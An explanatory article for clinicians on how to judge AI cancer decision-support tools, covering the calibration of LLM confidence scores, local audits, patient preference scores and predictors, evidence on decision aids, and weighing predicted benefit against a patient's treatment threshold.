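The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 83% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.086. Claude Opus 4.6 was right less often, 76% of the time, but had a lower ECE of 0.069. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.367, far worse than stating 50% for every answer. A hospital therefore needs to know exactly which model its vendor runs, and whether the vendor has changed it since the validation study.

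*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of computing a model's confidence in its diagnosis during a medical consultation. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 diagnosed 583 cases from three datasets. Each case was revealed in six stages, from a single exchange or sentence to the full record, and the models made a diagnosis at each stage. Eleven of the 27 methods worked with GPT-4.1.

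When GPT-4.1 stated its confidence as a percentage, the average rose almost exactly in step with its average accuracy as the record filled up, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But a clinician with one patient needs a score that separates right from wrong diagnoses in individual cases, and there the results were much weaker. The best standard method of asking a model for its confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The correlation can be almost perfect despite this because it compares only six averages, one for each stage, and doesn't measure how well the model separates right from wrong diagnoses among patients with equally full records.

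Confidence scores calculated in other ways can also mislead. One method averages the probabilities that an LLM assigned to each piece of text it produced. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", the model gave the first fragment, "Ant", a low probability. The remaining fragments were almost certain once "Ant" was in place, which raised the average to 75%. Another method measures how often the model gives the same answer across repeated runs, but a model trained on a great deal of text about flu may answer "flu" every time for a patient whose only symptom is a fever. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also found that agreement-based confidence was too high on hard clinical problems, though the models it tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old.

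Some methods for scoring confidence worked on one dataset and failed on another. With Llama-3.1, a method based on the spread of the model's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on cases from medical licensing exams but 0.50, no better than chance, on simulated doctor–patient dialogues. So a vendor's validation on tidy case summaries is weak evidence that a score will be reliable on a hospital's own notes.

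Developers can train a model directly for calibration. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with log(c) when its diagnosis was right and log(1 − c) when it was wrong, where c is the stated confidence. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is −0.61 when it states 0.70 and −0.93 when it states 0.95, so it does best by stating its true chance of being right. Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.069 to 0.037. The patients all had one of four abdominal diseases, so a cancer tool would need the same training on cancer cases with agreed answers.

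### When a decisive fact is missing

Cancer records often lack information that determines treatment, such as a pending biomarker result. A good confidence score should be lower when that information is missing.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. Confidence hardly moved. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's fell from 81% to 80% and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. The paper treats this as a failure, but the warnings removed no clinical facts and accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, so lowering its confidence would have made it less accurate as an estimate. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged between 97% and 99% confidence with or without a warning, but was right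 half the time.

The researchers then deleted the correct answer from each question and added the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, but GPT-4o's was still 86%. Mistral-7B answered 76% of questions wrongly with more than 80% confidence.

These questions still contained all their clinical details, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information". The experiment is closer to a different danger in oncology, where the best treatment is missing from the tool's list, perhaps because the drug is newer than the guideline edition the tool uses. The results suggest that many models would pick another treatment on the list and give it a high score.

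Tools that search the record themselves can also miss facts in it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models worked through blood-cancer cases. They had three rounds to request data before choosing a diagnosis and treatment. The best model was right 68% of the time. The models requested 57% of the available data in the first round but only 26% in the last, so they often did not see genetic results that were critical for choosing treatment. Most of their written reasoning scored well on a clinical rubric, but those scores did not track accuracy. Even when a tool's explanation is convincing, clinicians still need to check which results it has read.

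*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to trials, has the most useful test design for a hospital. The study used 100 pairs of records in which one version lacked an irrelevant detail, such as unrelated medical history. In another 100 pairs, one version lacked a fact needed to judge the match, such as a biomarker, the disease stage or a previous treatment. Removing irrelevant details changed the confidence score only slightly, while removing critical facts lowered it more. An equal drop in both sets would have meant that the score depended on the length of the record.

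### A local audit

A hospital can check a tool's calibration on its own patients. It should use consecutive cases, since staff who pick cases tend to pick memorable ones. Reviewers should judge each recommendation without seeing its score or the treatment the patient received.

The reviewers should also be people rather than LLMs. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that an LLM judge agreed with human experts on the best system but ranked the others differently. The experts' satisfaction with the recommendations was between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the systems tended to suggest more aggressive treatment than the tumor board had. An audit should therefore record whether each rejected recommendation would have meant too much treatment or too little.

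Here is an example with invented numbers. A tool states 90% on 50 local cases, and the reviewers accept 38 of its recommendations, or 76%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.76, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 63% to 86%, which excludes the stated 90%. If the true rate were 90%, a sample of 50 would produce 38 or fewer acceptances only about three times in 1,000.

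If the hospital wants to include the vendor's own evidence, it can treat the vendor's 90% as worth a certain number of earlier cases. If it is worth 20 cases, that adds 18 acceptances, and the combined estimate is (38 + 18) / (50 + 20) = 56/70, or 80%. The choice of 20 is a judgement, and using 100 instead would give 85%. The weight should be small if the vendor tested different patients, used another model version or will not share its data.

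A low local figure does not mean that the vendor's figure was false. Suppose the hospital had decided before the audit to count straightforward and complex cases separately, and finds this:

| Invented audit results | Cases | Accepted | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 23 | 22 | 96% | 79% to 99% |
| Complex | 27 | 16 | 59% | 41% to 75% |
| All | 50 | 38 | 76% | 63% to 86% |

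If 85% of the vendor's test cases were straightforward and the tool did as well on each type of case as it did in these 50, reviewers would have accepted about 90% in the vendor's test. Both overall figures would be correct and would differ only because of the mix of patients. Neither would be accurate for an individual patient, since 76% is probably too low for a man with a straightforward case and is too high for one with a complex case. The tool gave all 50 cases the same score, so its confidence did not vary with difficulty.

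Changes in the patient population affect outcome probabilities in the same way. Suppose a tool was trained on data from men treated years ago, 20% of whom had a recurrence, and better scans and drugs have since halved that rate. The tool may still rank men correctly by risk, but it will predict a 20% risk for groups in which 10% now have a recurrence. A drug that prevents a quarter of recurrences would then appear to lower risk by 5 percentage points when it actually lowers it by 2.5.

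Like the concordance studies, the audit measures only whether specialists approve of the advice. To learn whether the tool helps patients, the hospital would need to compare patients treated with and without it. The audit also covers only recommendations scored at 90%, so it cannot show whether a 70% score is accurate or whether low scores indicate bad advice. And 50 cases include few patients of any rare type. If six patients were over 80 years old and reviewers accepted the recommendations for three of them, the interval for the acceptance rate would run from 19% to 81%.

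### Updating the score from clinicians' corrections

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, turned this kind of audit into a continuous process. The researchers work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. They used GPT-5-mini to read the treatment histories of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decide whether each change of drugs began a new "line" of therapy. Each time clinicians confirm or reverse one of these calls, the method updates its confidence in similar calls:

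chance that a call is wrong = (reversals + 4 × starting estimate) / (calls reviewed + 4)

The invented audit uses the same calculation, but with a weight of 20 instead of 4: (12 + 20 × 0.10) / (50 + 20) = 20% wrong, or 80% right. A weight of 4 would give 77% right. The audit's starting estimate came from the vendor, whereas Oni and colleagues took theirs from how consistently clinicians had ruled on similar changes of treatment.

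In a simulation of the process on 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already labelled, the method had an expected calibration error of 0.058 and a Brier score of 0.093 among patients not yet reviewed. The model's self-reported confidence did worse, at 0.278 and 0.195. The model had rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its calls, so the ratings barely distinguished one call from another. To bring the share of patients with an uncorrected error down to 5%, clinicians would have had to review 45% of patients using the new scores, compared with 62% using self-reported confidence.

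The task was to label past treatment, a question that is easier to settle than which treatment to choose next. The clinicians had also made their decisions for an earlier study, independently of the model. In a clinic, they would see the tool's advice first, and if they accepted bad advice out of habit, the method would give that advice a higher confidence score.

GPT-5-mini was right on 93% of the 780 changes of treatment, but its accuracy depended on the kind of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the total, and the model was wrong on fewer than 1% of them. It was wrong on 28% of the changes involving a stem-cell transplant, which made up 8.7% of the total but 34% of the errors. The overall figure would therefore badly mislead a clinician whose patient had just had a transplant.

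### Checks for one patient

The urologist can make four checks before giving the score any weight.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Do the validation data include enough patients like this one in age, other illnesses, ancestry and cancer subtype? | The vendor gives only an overall figure, or the study excluded such patients or had only a handful |
| Does the tool have the correct stage, biomarkers and earlier treatments? | A value differs from the original report, or the tool has filled a gap with an assumption |
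| Is the guideline version current? | The tool shows no edition or date, or the guideline has changed since |
| Does the score fall when a decisive fact is removed? | It stays the same, or falls no more than when an irrelevant fact is removed |

It can be hard to spot which patients were excluded from the validation data. The supplier of the myeloma records routinely left out patients with a second primary cancer, so the calibration figures may not apply to them. Age and other illnesses matter because they change both how the disease behaves and which treatments are safe. Ancestry matters especially for tools that use inherited gene variants, since genetic databases have less evidence on variants found mainly in people of non-European ancestry. The 66-year-old is otherwise healthy and has a common cancer, so most prostate datasets should include many men like him. The urologist should still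 ask for the results in unfavourable intermediate-risk disease, because a dataset made up mostly of low-risk men could produce a good overall figure even if the score is unreliable for his risk group.

The urologist should check the tool's PSA, Grade Group and scan results against the original reports. Earlier treatments need particularly careful checking. In myeloma, for example, whether a transplant counts as a new line of treatment depends on whether doctors gave it to consolidate the first treatment or because the cancer had returned. The reason is often missing from the records, so someone who knows the patient has to supply it.

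A tool that uses the prostate cancer guideline from before its April 2026 amendment may still give sound advice for this man, but the urologist would have to check whether the amendment affects his case. If the vendor validated the tool against that same old edition, its score can also look more reliable than it is.

To check whether the score responds to missing information, the hospital should remove facts one at a time from a test copy of the record, never the live one. The urologist, or a colleague who manages the software, first runs the unchanged case several times, because scores can move for no clinical reason. When Ren and colleagues added paraphrases of information already in the record, the confidence that Llama-3.1 stated for a single case varied by nearly half its average value. The urologist or colleague then removes an irrelevant detail, such as an old wrist fracture, and runs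 the case again. Finally, they restore that detail, remove the Grade Group and run it once more. Without the Grade Group, nobody can place the man in the right risk group, so the score should fall clearly or the tool should decline to rank the options.

The urologist can also test the tool by changing a fact. If Grade Group 1 replaces Grade Group 3 and the patient's other findings are low-risk, the recommendation should change to active surveillance, though the score may stay high. If the urologist removes the Grade Group and the score stays at 92%, the tool either doesn't use the biopsy result or fills in an assumed one. The urologist should then disregard the score and judge the recommendation from the biopsy, the scans and the guideline.

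## Finding out what the patient wants and what the tool assumes

The urologist's screen also shows "Preference match: high" beside surgery. Surgery and radiotherapy control the cancer about equally well, so a higher preference rating for surgery must depend on an assumption about side effects, perhaps that this man would rather accept a higher risk of incontinence than take hormone drugs for months.

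### Asking the patient

Most clinicians start with an open question, such as what worries the patient most about each treatment. The answer can bring up things that no form lists. A patient may look after a disabled wife, for example, and be unable to travel to radiotherapy every weekday for several weeks. But how much the clinician learns depends on their skill and time, and patients hold back. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, list some reasons: patients fear negative comments, get lost in medical terms, or think the staff are too busy. Software also cannot use the answer until somebody turns it into numbers, and two clinicians could choose quite different numbers for "I want to see my grandchildren grow up".

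Values-clarification exercises have more structure. *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids* describes two techniques. One presents each option in enough detail for the patient to imagine its physical, emotional and social effects. The other guides him through the benefits and harms so he can work out which matter most. On a form, this often means rating each one from 0 to 10. Ratings are quick to collect and give the clinician a place to start, but they are little use if the patient gives everything a 10. Nearly every man would like to be cured, continent and sexually active, and a tool that turns such ratings into weights will treat all three as equally important.

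In a trade-off question, the patient has to choose what she would give up to gain something else. A clinician might ask a woman whether she would accept chemotherapy if it prevented one relapse among 100 women like her, then three, then five, until her answer changes. The number at which it changes is the smallest benefit that would make the treatment worthwhile for her, and the clinician can compare it with the predicted benefit.

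Researchers use a similar method, the time trade-off, to put a value on a state of health. If a man finds ten years with incontinence as good as nine years in full health, a year with incontinence is worth 0.9 of a healthy year to him. Some of the tools that Fusiak and colleagues reviewed use such values. One helps doctors decide whether to remove part of the skull after a severe stroke to relieve pressure on the brain. It ranks the possible results by how the patient values survival and disability. Trade-off questions are hard to answer, though. Some people refuse to give up any length of life, and the answer can depend on the number the clinician starts with.

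A discrete-choice survey does not ask for numbers at all. It shows the patient pairs of imaginary treatments, which differ in features such as the risk of incontinence and the need for hormone drugs, and asks which he would take. After many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature counted. Suppose it gives each case of incontinence per 100 men a value of −0.10 and a course of hormone drugs a value of −0.9 (both numbers are invented). Avoiding the drugs is then worth 0.9 / 0.10 = 9 extra cases of incontinence per 100 men. The model also predicts choices:

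chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of X − value of Y))

In the NICE figures, 6 in 100 men have moderate to severe incontinence six months after radiotherapy and 19 in 100 after surgery. Radiotherapy with hormone drugs therefore has a value of 6 × (−0.10) − 0.9 = −1.5, and surgery has a value of 19 × (−0.10) = −1.9. On these two features alone, the model gives a 60% chance that the man would choose radiotherapy.

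One patient rarely answers enough questions for a reliable estimate, so researchers usually pool many people's answers. The average may fit none of them. If half the men dread incontinence and half dread the drugs, the pooled result can look as if men mildly dislike both. The survey also doesn't measure how much people care about anything left out of the imaginary treatments, such as the daily travel.

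The wording of a question can change the answer, which researchers call a framing effect. If chemotherapy lowers relapses from 15 to 12 per 100 women, a clinician can say that it prevents three relapses per 100 women or that it prevents one relapse in five. A woman may decline the treatment after hearing the first description and accept it after hearing the second. The clinician can ask both ways, and if her answer changes, neither answer is ready to enter into a tool.

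Preferences also change with illness. Someone who wants every possible treatment for an early cancer may put comfort first once it has spread. A man who cannot imagine living with incontinence pads may find them easier or harder to live with after a year. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) describe an argument by Herington and Kluger, two critics of AI preference prediction, that patients are often poor judges of what they will want later. A recorded preference therefore needs a date, and the clinician should ask again when the disease or the options change.

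Relatives often answer for the patient, sometimes while he is in the room. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, even when they know him well. Their presence can also affect the patient's answers. Earp and colleagues note that people planning future care can feel pressure to play up family or religious values and play down their wish for personal freedom. Talking with the patient alone for a few minutes helps with both problems.

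### The evidence on decision aids

Values-clarification exercises are part of decision aids, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly than match scores. The latest review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Fifteen of the trials were on breast cancer treatment and 11 were on prostate cancer treatment. The comparison groups received usual care, which ranged from general information to nothing.

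| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 |
| Unsure of own values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 |
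| Patient left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
| Regret | No clear difference | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |
| Consultation length, aid used beforehand | No clear difference | 7.8 minutes shorter to 1.9 longer | 5 |
| Consultation length, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.8 to 2.2 longer | 8 |

The first row matters most for matching treatment to preferences. If 40 in 100 patients would otherwise make an informed choice that fits their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise this to 70. The reviewers have only moderate certainty in this result, compared with high certainty for knowledge, accurate risk perception and regret. In 161 of the trials, they could not tell whether participants or staff knew who had received the aid. Knowing this could easily affect how informed people say they feel, but it should have less effect on a test of facts.

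None of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, according to NZ Doctor's summary of the review. So if men chose radiotherapy to protect their continence, the trials do not show whether they stayed continent.

The evidence for cancer alone is weaker. Chen and colleagues pooled 30 trials with 4,303 patients, including 14 trials on breast cancer and four on prostate cancer. Knowledge improved by 0.91 standard deviations, a large effect, but results varied so much between trials that the certainty is low. Statistical tests also suggested that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Chen and colleagues report that correcting for this by adding 15 hypothetical missing trials left the result almost unchanged. Adding that many trials should normally change the estimate, so the correction offers little reassurance.

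Decisional conflict (uncertainty about which option to take) fell by 0.23 standard deviations. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, that is less than 5 points, and Chen and colleagues had set 10 points as the smallest difference that matters clinically. For satisfaction with the decision, the confidence interval runs from 0.42 standard deviations worse to 0.48 better. That is too wide to rule out a useful gain or a real loss, though they conclude that the aids do not improve satisfaction.

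Evidence on AI tools is much weaker. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviewed 78 studies, of which 30 were conceptual papers and only six were experiments. It lists neglect of patient preferences among the main risks of using AI in these decisions. An AI tool that helps a patient learn about his options and work out his priorities might share some of the benefits of decision aids, but one that assigns him preferences without asking leaves out the help that the trials tested.

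### Where a tool gets its preference data

A preference match score needs preferences to match, and a tool can get them from several places.

| Source | What the tool might hold for the 66-year-old | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His own answers | Ratings from a form he filled in last week | He may have answered before anyone explained the options |
| His medical record | A note from 2021 that he "would rather avoid surgery" on his knee | It is old, concerns another decision and is in a doctor's words |
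| Population averages | Average weights from a survey of men with prostate cancer | He may be far from the average |
| People like him | The treatments that married, retired men of his age received | Those choices also reflect cost, access and their doctors' advice |

The patient's own answers are the best source if the tool keeps them up to date. iCanDecide, a decision aid for breast cancer, records the patient's preferences and lets her clinician see them, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. The same study reports that Watson for Oncology used 270 patient attributes for breast cancer. Its examples are all medical, such as other illnesses, tumour characteristics and earlier treatment, although the study notes that patients' preferences can influence the treatment of advanced disease.

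A tool that infers a patient's wishes from similar people can report a hospital's habits instead. If surgeons at one hospital operate on 92 of every 100 men with similar findings, software trained on its records may infer that such men "prefer" surgery, when many of them just took their surgeon's advice. The tool's confidence score and its preference match would then both reflect the same habit, and the urologist could mistake them for two separate reasons to operate.

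### Predicting preferences with AI

The best-developed argument for inferring preferences concerns patients who can no longer make their own decisions. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write an advance directive, a statement of the treatment they would want in that situation. Relatives then have to guess, often under great strain.

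In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool to estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various medical scenarios. The tool would then base its estimate on the patient's characteristics, such as age, education and religion. Critics replied that a decision about one person should rest on that person's own values, even if the group statistics are accurate.

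To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, 2024) proposed a separate predictor for each patient. Developers would fine-tune an LLM (train it further) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. When most of the same group answered the design's critics in 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested it.

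The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The best accuracy was 70.6%, or about three wrong predictions in ten. The developers describe this as on par with or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how much people agree. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, a tool that predicts refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time without distinguishing between individuals.

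Earp and colleagues argue that a preference predictor should be compared with relatives, who are also fallible and sensitive to framing. A predictor could be useful even if it is no more accurate than they are, because some patients have no relatives to ask and because relatives might find comfort in sharing the burden. As evidence that the technology can improve, they cite a study in which an LLM given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the model in that study was given the interview transcript when it made its predictions. A fine-tuned model retains only traces of the material it was trained on, so she expects it to do worse.

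Other critics doubt that the output would be stable, since small changes in a prompt can change an LLM's answer. They also worry that social media posts show how people want to appear, and that a model with too little personal data will default to the views most common in its general training data. Earp and colleagues treat these as design and testing problems. Researchers could ask healthy people what they would want in specific scenarios, then compare the answers with predictions from the tool and from relatives. This would measure accuracy for hypothetical choices, but Earp and colleagues accept that no method can confirm what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

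Marchegiani's main argument is harder to answer. If the patient's emails and records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family and doctors can read them directly, with the date and context that training removes. If they contain none, the model still produces an answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, and the family cannot tell that it came from patterns in other people's writing. She proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

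Her two cases omit a third, in which a person may have left hundreds of remarks that reveal little individually but together suggest a pattern. A model might detect that pattern where a reader would not. Even so, an example that Earp and colleagues use to defend their predictor supports her proposal. In it, the model justifies a prediction by citing a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in a certain state. The family would need to see that email, because an LLM can invent a quotation, and the prediction would then add little.

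A critique in Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that relatives and clinicians might feel morally or legally bound to follow an accurate predictor, even when they believe another choice would be better for the patient.

Most of this case for prediction disappears when the patient can answer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual principle for adults who can make their own decisions, which is to respect their autonomy and be guided by their wishes. The 66-year-old can tell his urologist what he wants. Ballantyne and Style, two of the critics whom Earp and colleagues answer, suggest that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive for a person to correct while still able to. A cancer tool could help him in the same way by drafting a list of priorities, provided that he edits it before the tool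 ranks anything. For someone whose cancer has spread to the brain, recording those priorities early could also spare the family from having to guess later.

### When "preference score" means something else

A treatment's "preference score" may not reflect the patient's preferences. *Rationale Generation Management* (Eggebraaten and Setnes, 2018), an IBM patent application, describes software that explains its ranking of treatments. The software starts with a preference score for each treatment, which can range from 0 to 10. Scores of 1–3 may mean "not recommended", 4–6 "for consideration" and 7–10 "recommended", the same three labels that Watson for Oncology used.

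The score indicates how suitable a treatment is, and in some versions assumes an ideal patient with no other conditions that would affect treatment. Doctors can supply the score, or software can compute it from trial results, journals and past use. The software accounts for the patient's own preferences separately, among the "exclusion factors" that can push a treatment down the list and in a profile it uses to tailor its explanation. In one example, removing a lung has a preference score of 8 but ranks 28th out of 30 treatments because the patient has severe chronic airways disease.

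A patent application describes what a product might do, so this one does not show that any hospital software uses the term this way. But a clinician who sees "preference: 8/10" should find out whether the score measures the patient's wishes or the treatment's suitability before repeating it to the patient.

### How a hidden weight changes the ranking

Even when the preferences do belong to the patient, the ranking depends on preference weights, the numbers for how much one outcome matters relative to another. Suppose a tool rates two treatments from 0 to 1 on efficacy and tolerability. Option A scores 0.80 on efficacy and 0.40 on tolerability, and option B scores 0.65 and 0.75. The tool multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results:

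total = w × efficacy + (1 − w) × tolerability

| Weight on efficacy (w) | Option A | Option B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 | A |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

A leads by 0.15 on efficacy and B leads by 0.35 on tolerability, so their totals are equal when 0.15w = 0.35(1 − w), which gives w = 0.70. A ranks first only if the weight on efficacy is higher than that. If the developers set the weight at 0.80 and the screen shows only the totals, the clinician sees A ahead by five points and cannot tell that B would better suit a patient who cares equally about both outcomes. Few people could say whether their own weight is 0.65 or 0.75, so neither option is clearly better for a patient in that range, and the tool should present them as close.

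A tool can also include weights that nobody deliberately chose. If a form lists efficacy as one item and incontinence, erectile problems and bowel trouble as three more, weighting all four equally gives efficacy only 0.25 of the total weight.

The choice of scale can also change which treatment ranks first, even when the patient's answers and the medical evidence stay the same. Some tools stretch each scale so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A would then score 1 on efficacy and 0 on tolerability, B would score the reverse, and the efficacy weight at which they tie would move from 0.70 to 0.50. With a weight of 0.60 on efficacy, B leads by 0.69 to 0.64 on the original scale, but A leads by 0.60 to 0.40 on the stretched one.

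Adding up scores also assumes that enough of one benefit can make up for any harm. A man who would refuse any treatment with a serious risk of permanent incontinence does not think that way, and a tool can represent his view only by removing those treatments from the list.

### Questions to ask about a match score

Before the urologist uses "Preference match: high", he should ask four questions.

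1. **Whose preferences are they?** They may belong to this man, to the average man in a survey, to men like him, or to the doctors who trained the software.
2. **When did he give them?** Answers from before his diagnosis, or from before anyone explained hormone treatment to him, may no longer hold.
3. **What are the weights?** The vendor should show them, say who chose them and state how far they would have to move before radiotherapy came first.
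4. **Has he confirmed them?** The urologist can show him the priorities in plain words, such as "avoiding hormone drugs matters more to you than avoiding incontinence", and ask if that is right. If the man says no, the urologist should correct the entry and run the ranking again.

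## Combining predicted benefit with the patient's preferences

Once the patient has confirmed his priorities, the clinician has to weigh them against what each treatment is likely to achieve. The clinician can do this by comparing a treatment's predicted absolute benefit with the smallest benefit for which the patient would accept its harms. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, call the predicted benefit D and the patient's threshold T. The patient should accept the treatment if D is larger than T and decline it if D is smaller. If the two are equal, either choice is reasonable.

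### Where the rule comes from

The rule follows from expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. For chemotherapy after breast surgery, the steps are:

1. Give the best outcome, no recurrence and no chemotherapy, a value of 1.
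2. Let E be the value a patient loses through a recurrence, and H the value she loses through chemotherapy, including side effects, risks and inconvenience.
3. Let p₀ be her chance of recurrence without chemotherapy and p₁ her chance with it. The expected value is 1 − p₀E without chemotherapy and 1 − p₁E − H with it.
4. Chemotherapy is better when the second value is larger, which simplifies to:

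p₀ − p₁ > H / E

The left side is the absolute benefit, D. The right side is the threshold, T, which is the harm of treatment divided by the harm of a recurrence. A woman with a threshold of five percentage points therefore regards a recurrence as 20 times as bad as chemotherapy.

The derivation assumes that treatment does the same harm whether or not the cancer returns. Vickers and colleagues consider this reasonable for chemotherapy, because its side effects are mostly temporary. They don't always consider it reasonable when a treatment causes lasting harm and the outcome to avoid is death. For example, a man left incontinent by prostate surgery lives with incontinence for fewer years if he dies early, so the rule is only approximate for him.

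### One prediction, two patients

In this invented case, a tool predicts that two women, Joan and Maria, each have an 18% chance of recurrence within ten years without chemotherapy and a 14% chance with it. The predicted benefit is four percentage points, with a plausible range of one to seven. Joan would accept chemotherapy for a benefit of two points, and Maria only for six.

| | Joan (T = 2 points) | Maria (T = 6 points) |
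|---|---|---|
| Harm of chemotherapy, if a recurrence counts as 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Expected harm without chemotherapy | 18 | 18 |
| Expected harm with chemotherapy | 14 + 2 = 16 | 14 + 6 = 20 |
| Better choice | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy |
| The choice reverses if the true benefit is | below 2 points | above 6 points |

The plausible range includes values that would reverse each woman's choice. If every value from one to seven were equally likely, the true benefit would have a one in six chance of being below Joan's threshold and the same chance of being above Maria's. Under expected utility, each woman should still keep her choice because the best estimate favours it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this with choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. Someone in a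 hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The range helps in deciding whether to look for more information first. A genomic test on the tumour would be worth having if its result could move the estimate past the woman's threshold.

Suppose the tool also labels chemotherapy "recommended, 92%". The label changes neither choice, because it is not in the calculation. If it means that 92% of specialists would advise chemotherapy, those specialists have compared the benefit with their own threshold, which may be closer to Joan's than to Maria's. The label should affect the decision only if it leads the oncologist to new information about benefit or harm, such as a test result she had missed. According to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026), Jason Efstathiou, a radiation oncologist at Harvard, made a similar point at a conference, saying that a cancer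 biomarker should change treatment only when it changes the estimated benefit, the harms or the patient's preference enough to alter the decision.

A calibration check can change the estimated benefit. Suppose the hospital finds that cancer recurs in women like these half as often as the tool predicts. If chemotherapy still prevents the same proportion of recurrences, the estimated benefit also halves.

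| | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy | Benefit | Plausible range | Joan | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 18% | 14% | 4 points | 1 to 7 | Accept | Decline |
| After recalibration | 9% | 7% | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 | Either choice | Decline |

Joan's clear decision is now a toss-up. Maria's is firmer than before, because the whole range lies below her threshold.

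Some tools give only the risk without treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows how to find the lowest untreated risk at which treatment is worthwhile, by dividing the patient's threshold by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. Chemotherapy here prevents two in nine recurrences, so Joan should accept it if her untreated risk is above 9%, and Maria if hers is above 27%.

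Djulbegovic and colleagues also split the threshold into the chance of harm from treatment and how bad the patient thinks that harm is compared with the disease. Suppose lasting numbness is the only harm that matters to these women, and 12 in 100 would get it. Maria thinks it is half as bad as a recurrence, so her threshold is six points. Joan thinks it is a sixth as bad, so hers is two. If a different drug worked equally well but caused numbness in only 6 in 100 women, Maria's threshold would fall to three points, and under the original prediction she should accept treatment. The oncologist therefore needs to check the tool's figures for side effects as carefully as its figures for recurrence.

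Real patients differ at least as much as Joan and Maria. *Adjuvant Systemic Therapy in Older Breast Cancer Women* describes a systematic review in which half of women would accept chemotherapy for a one-percentage-point improvement in the chance of survival or cure, and 72% would accept it for five points. Vickers and colleagues cite another survey in which a quarter of breast cancer patients wanted more than ten points. *How much survival benefit is necessary for breast cancer patients* reports that more than 60% of 101 women in Chile who had been through chemotherapy thought it worthwhile for one point or less. These women had already accepted the treatment once, so their thresholds may be lower than those of women choosing for the first time.

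### Predicted survival is not a treatment effect

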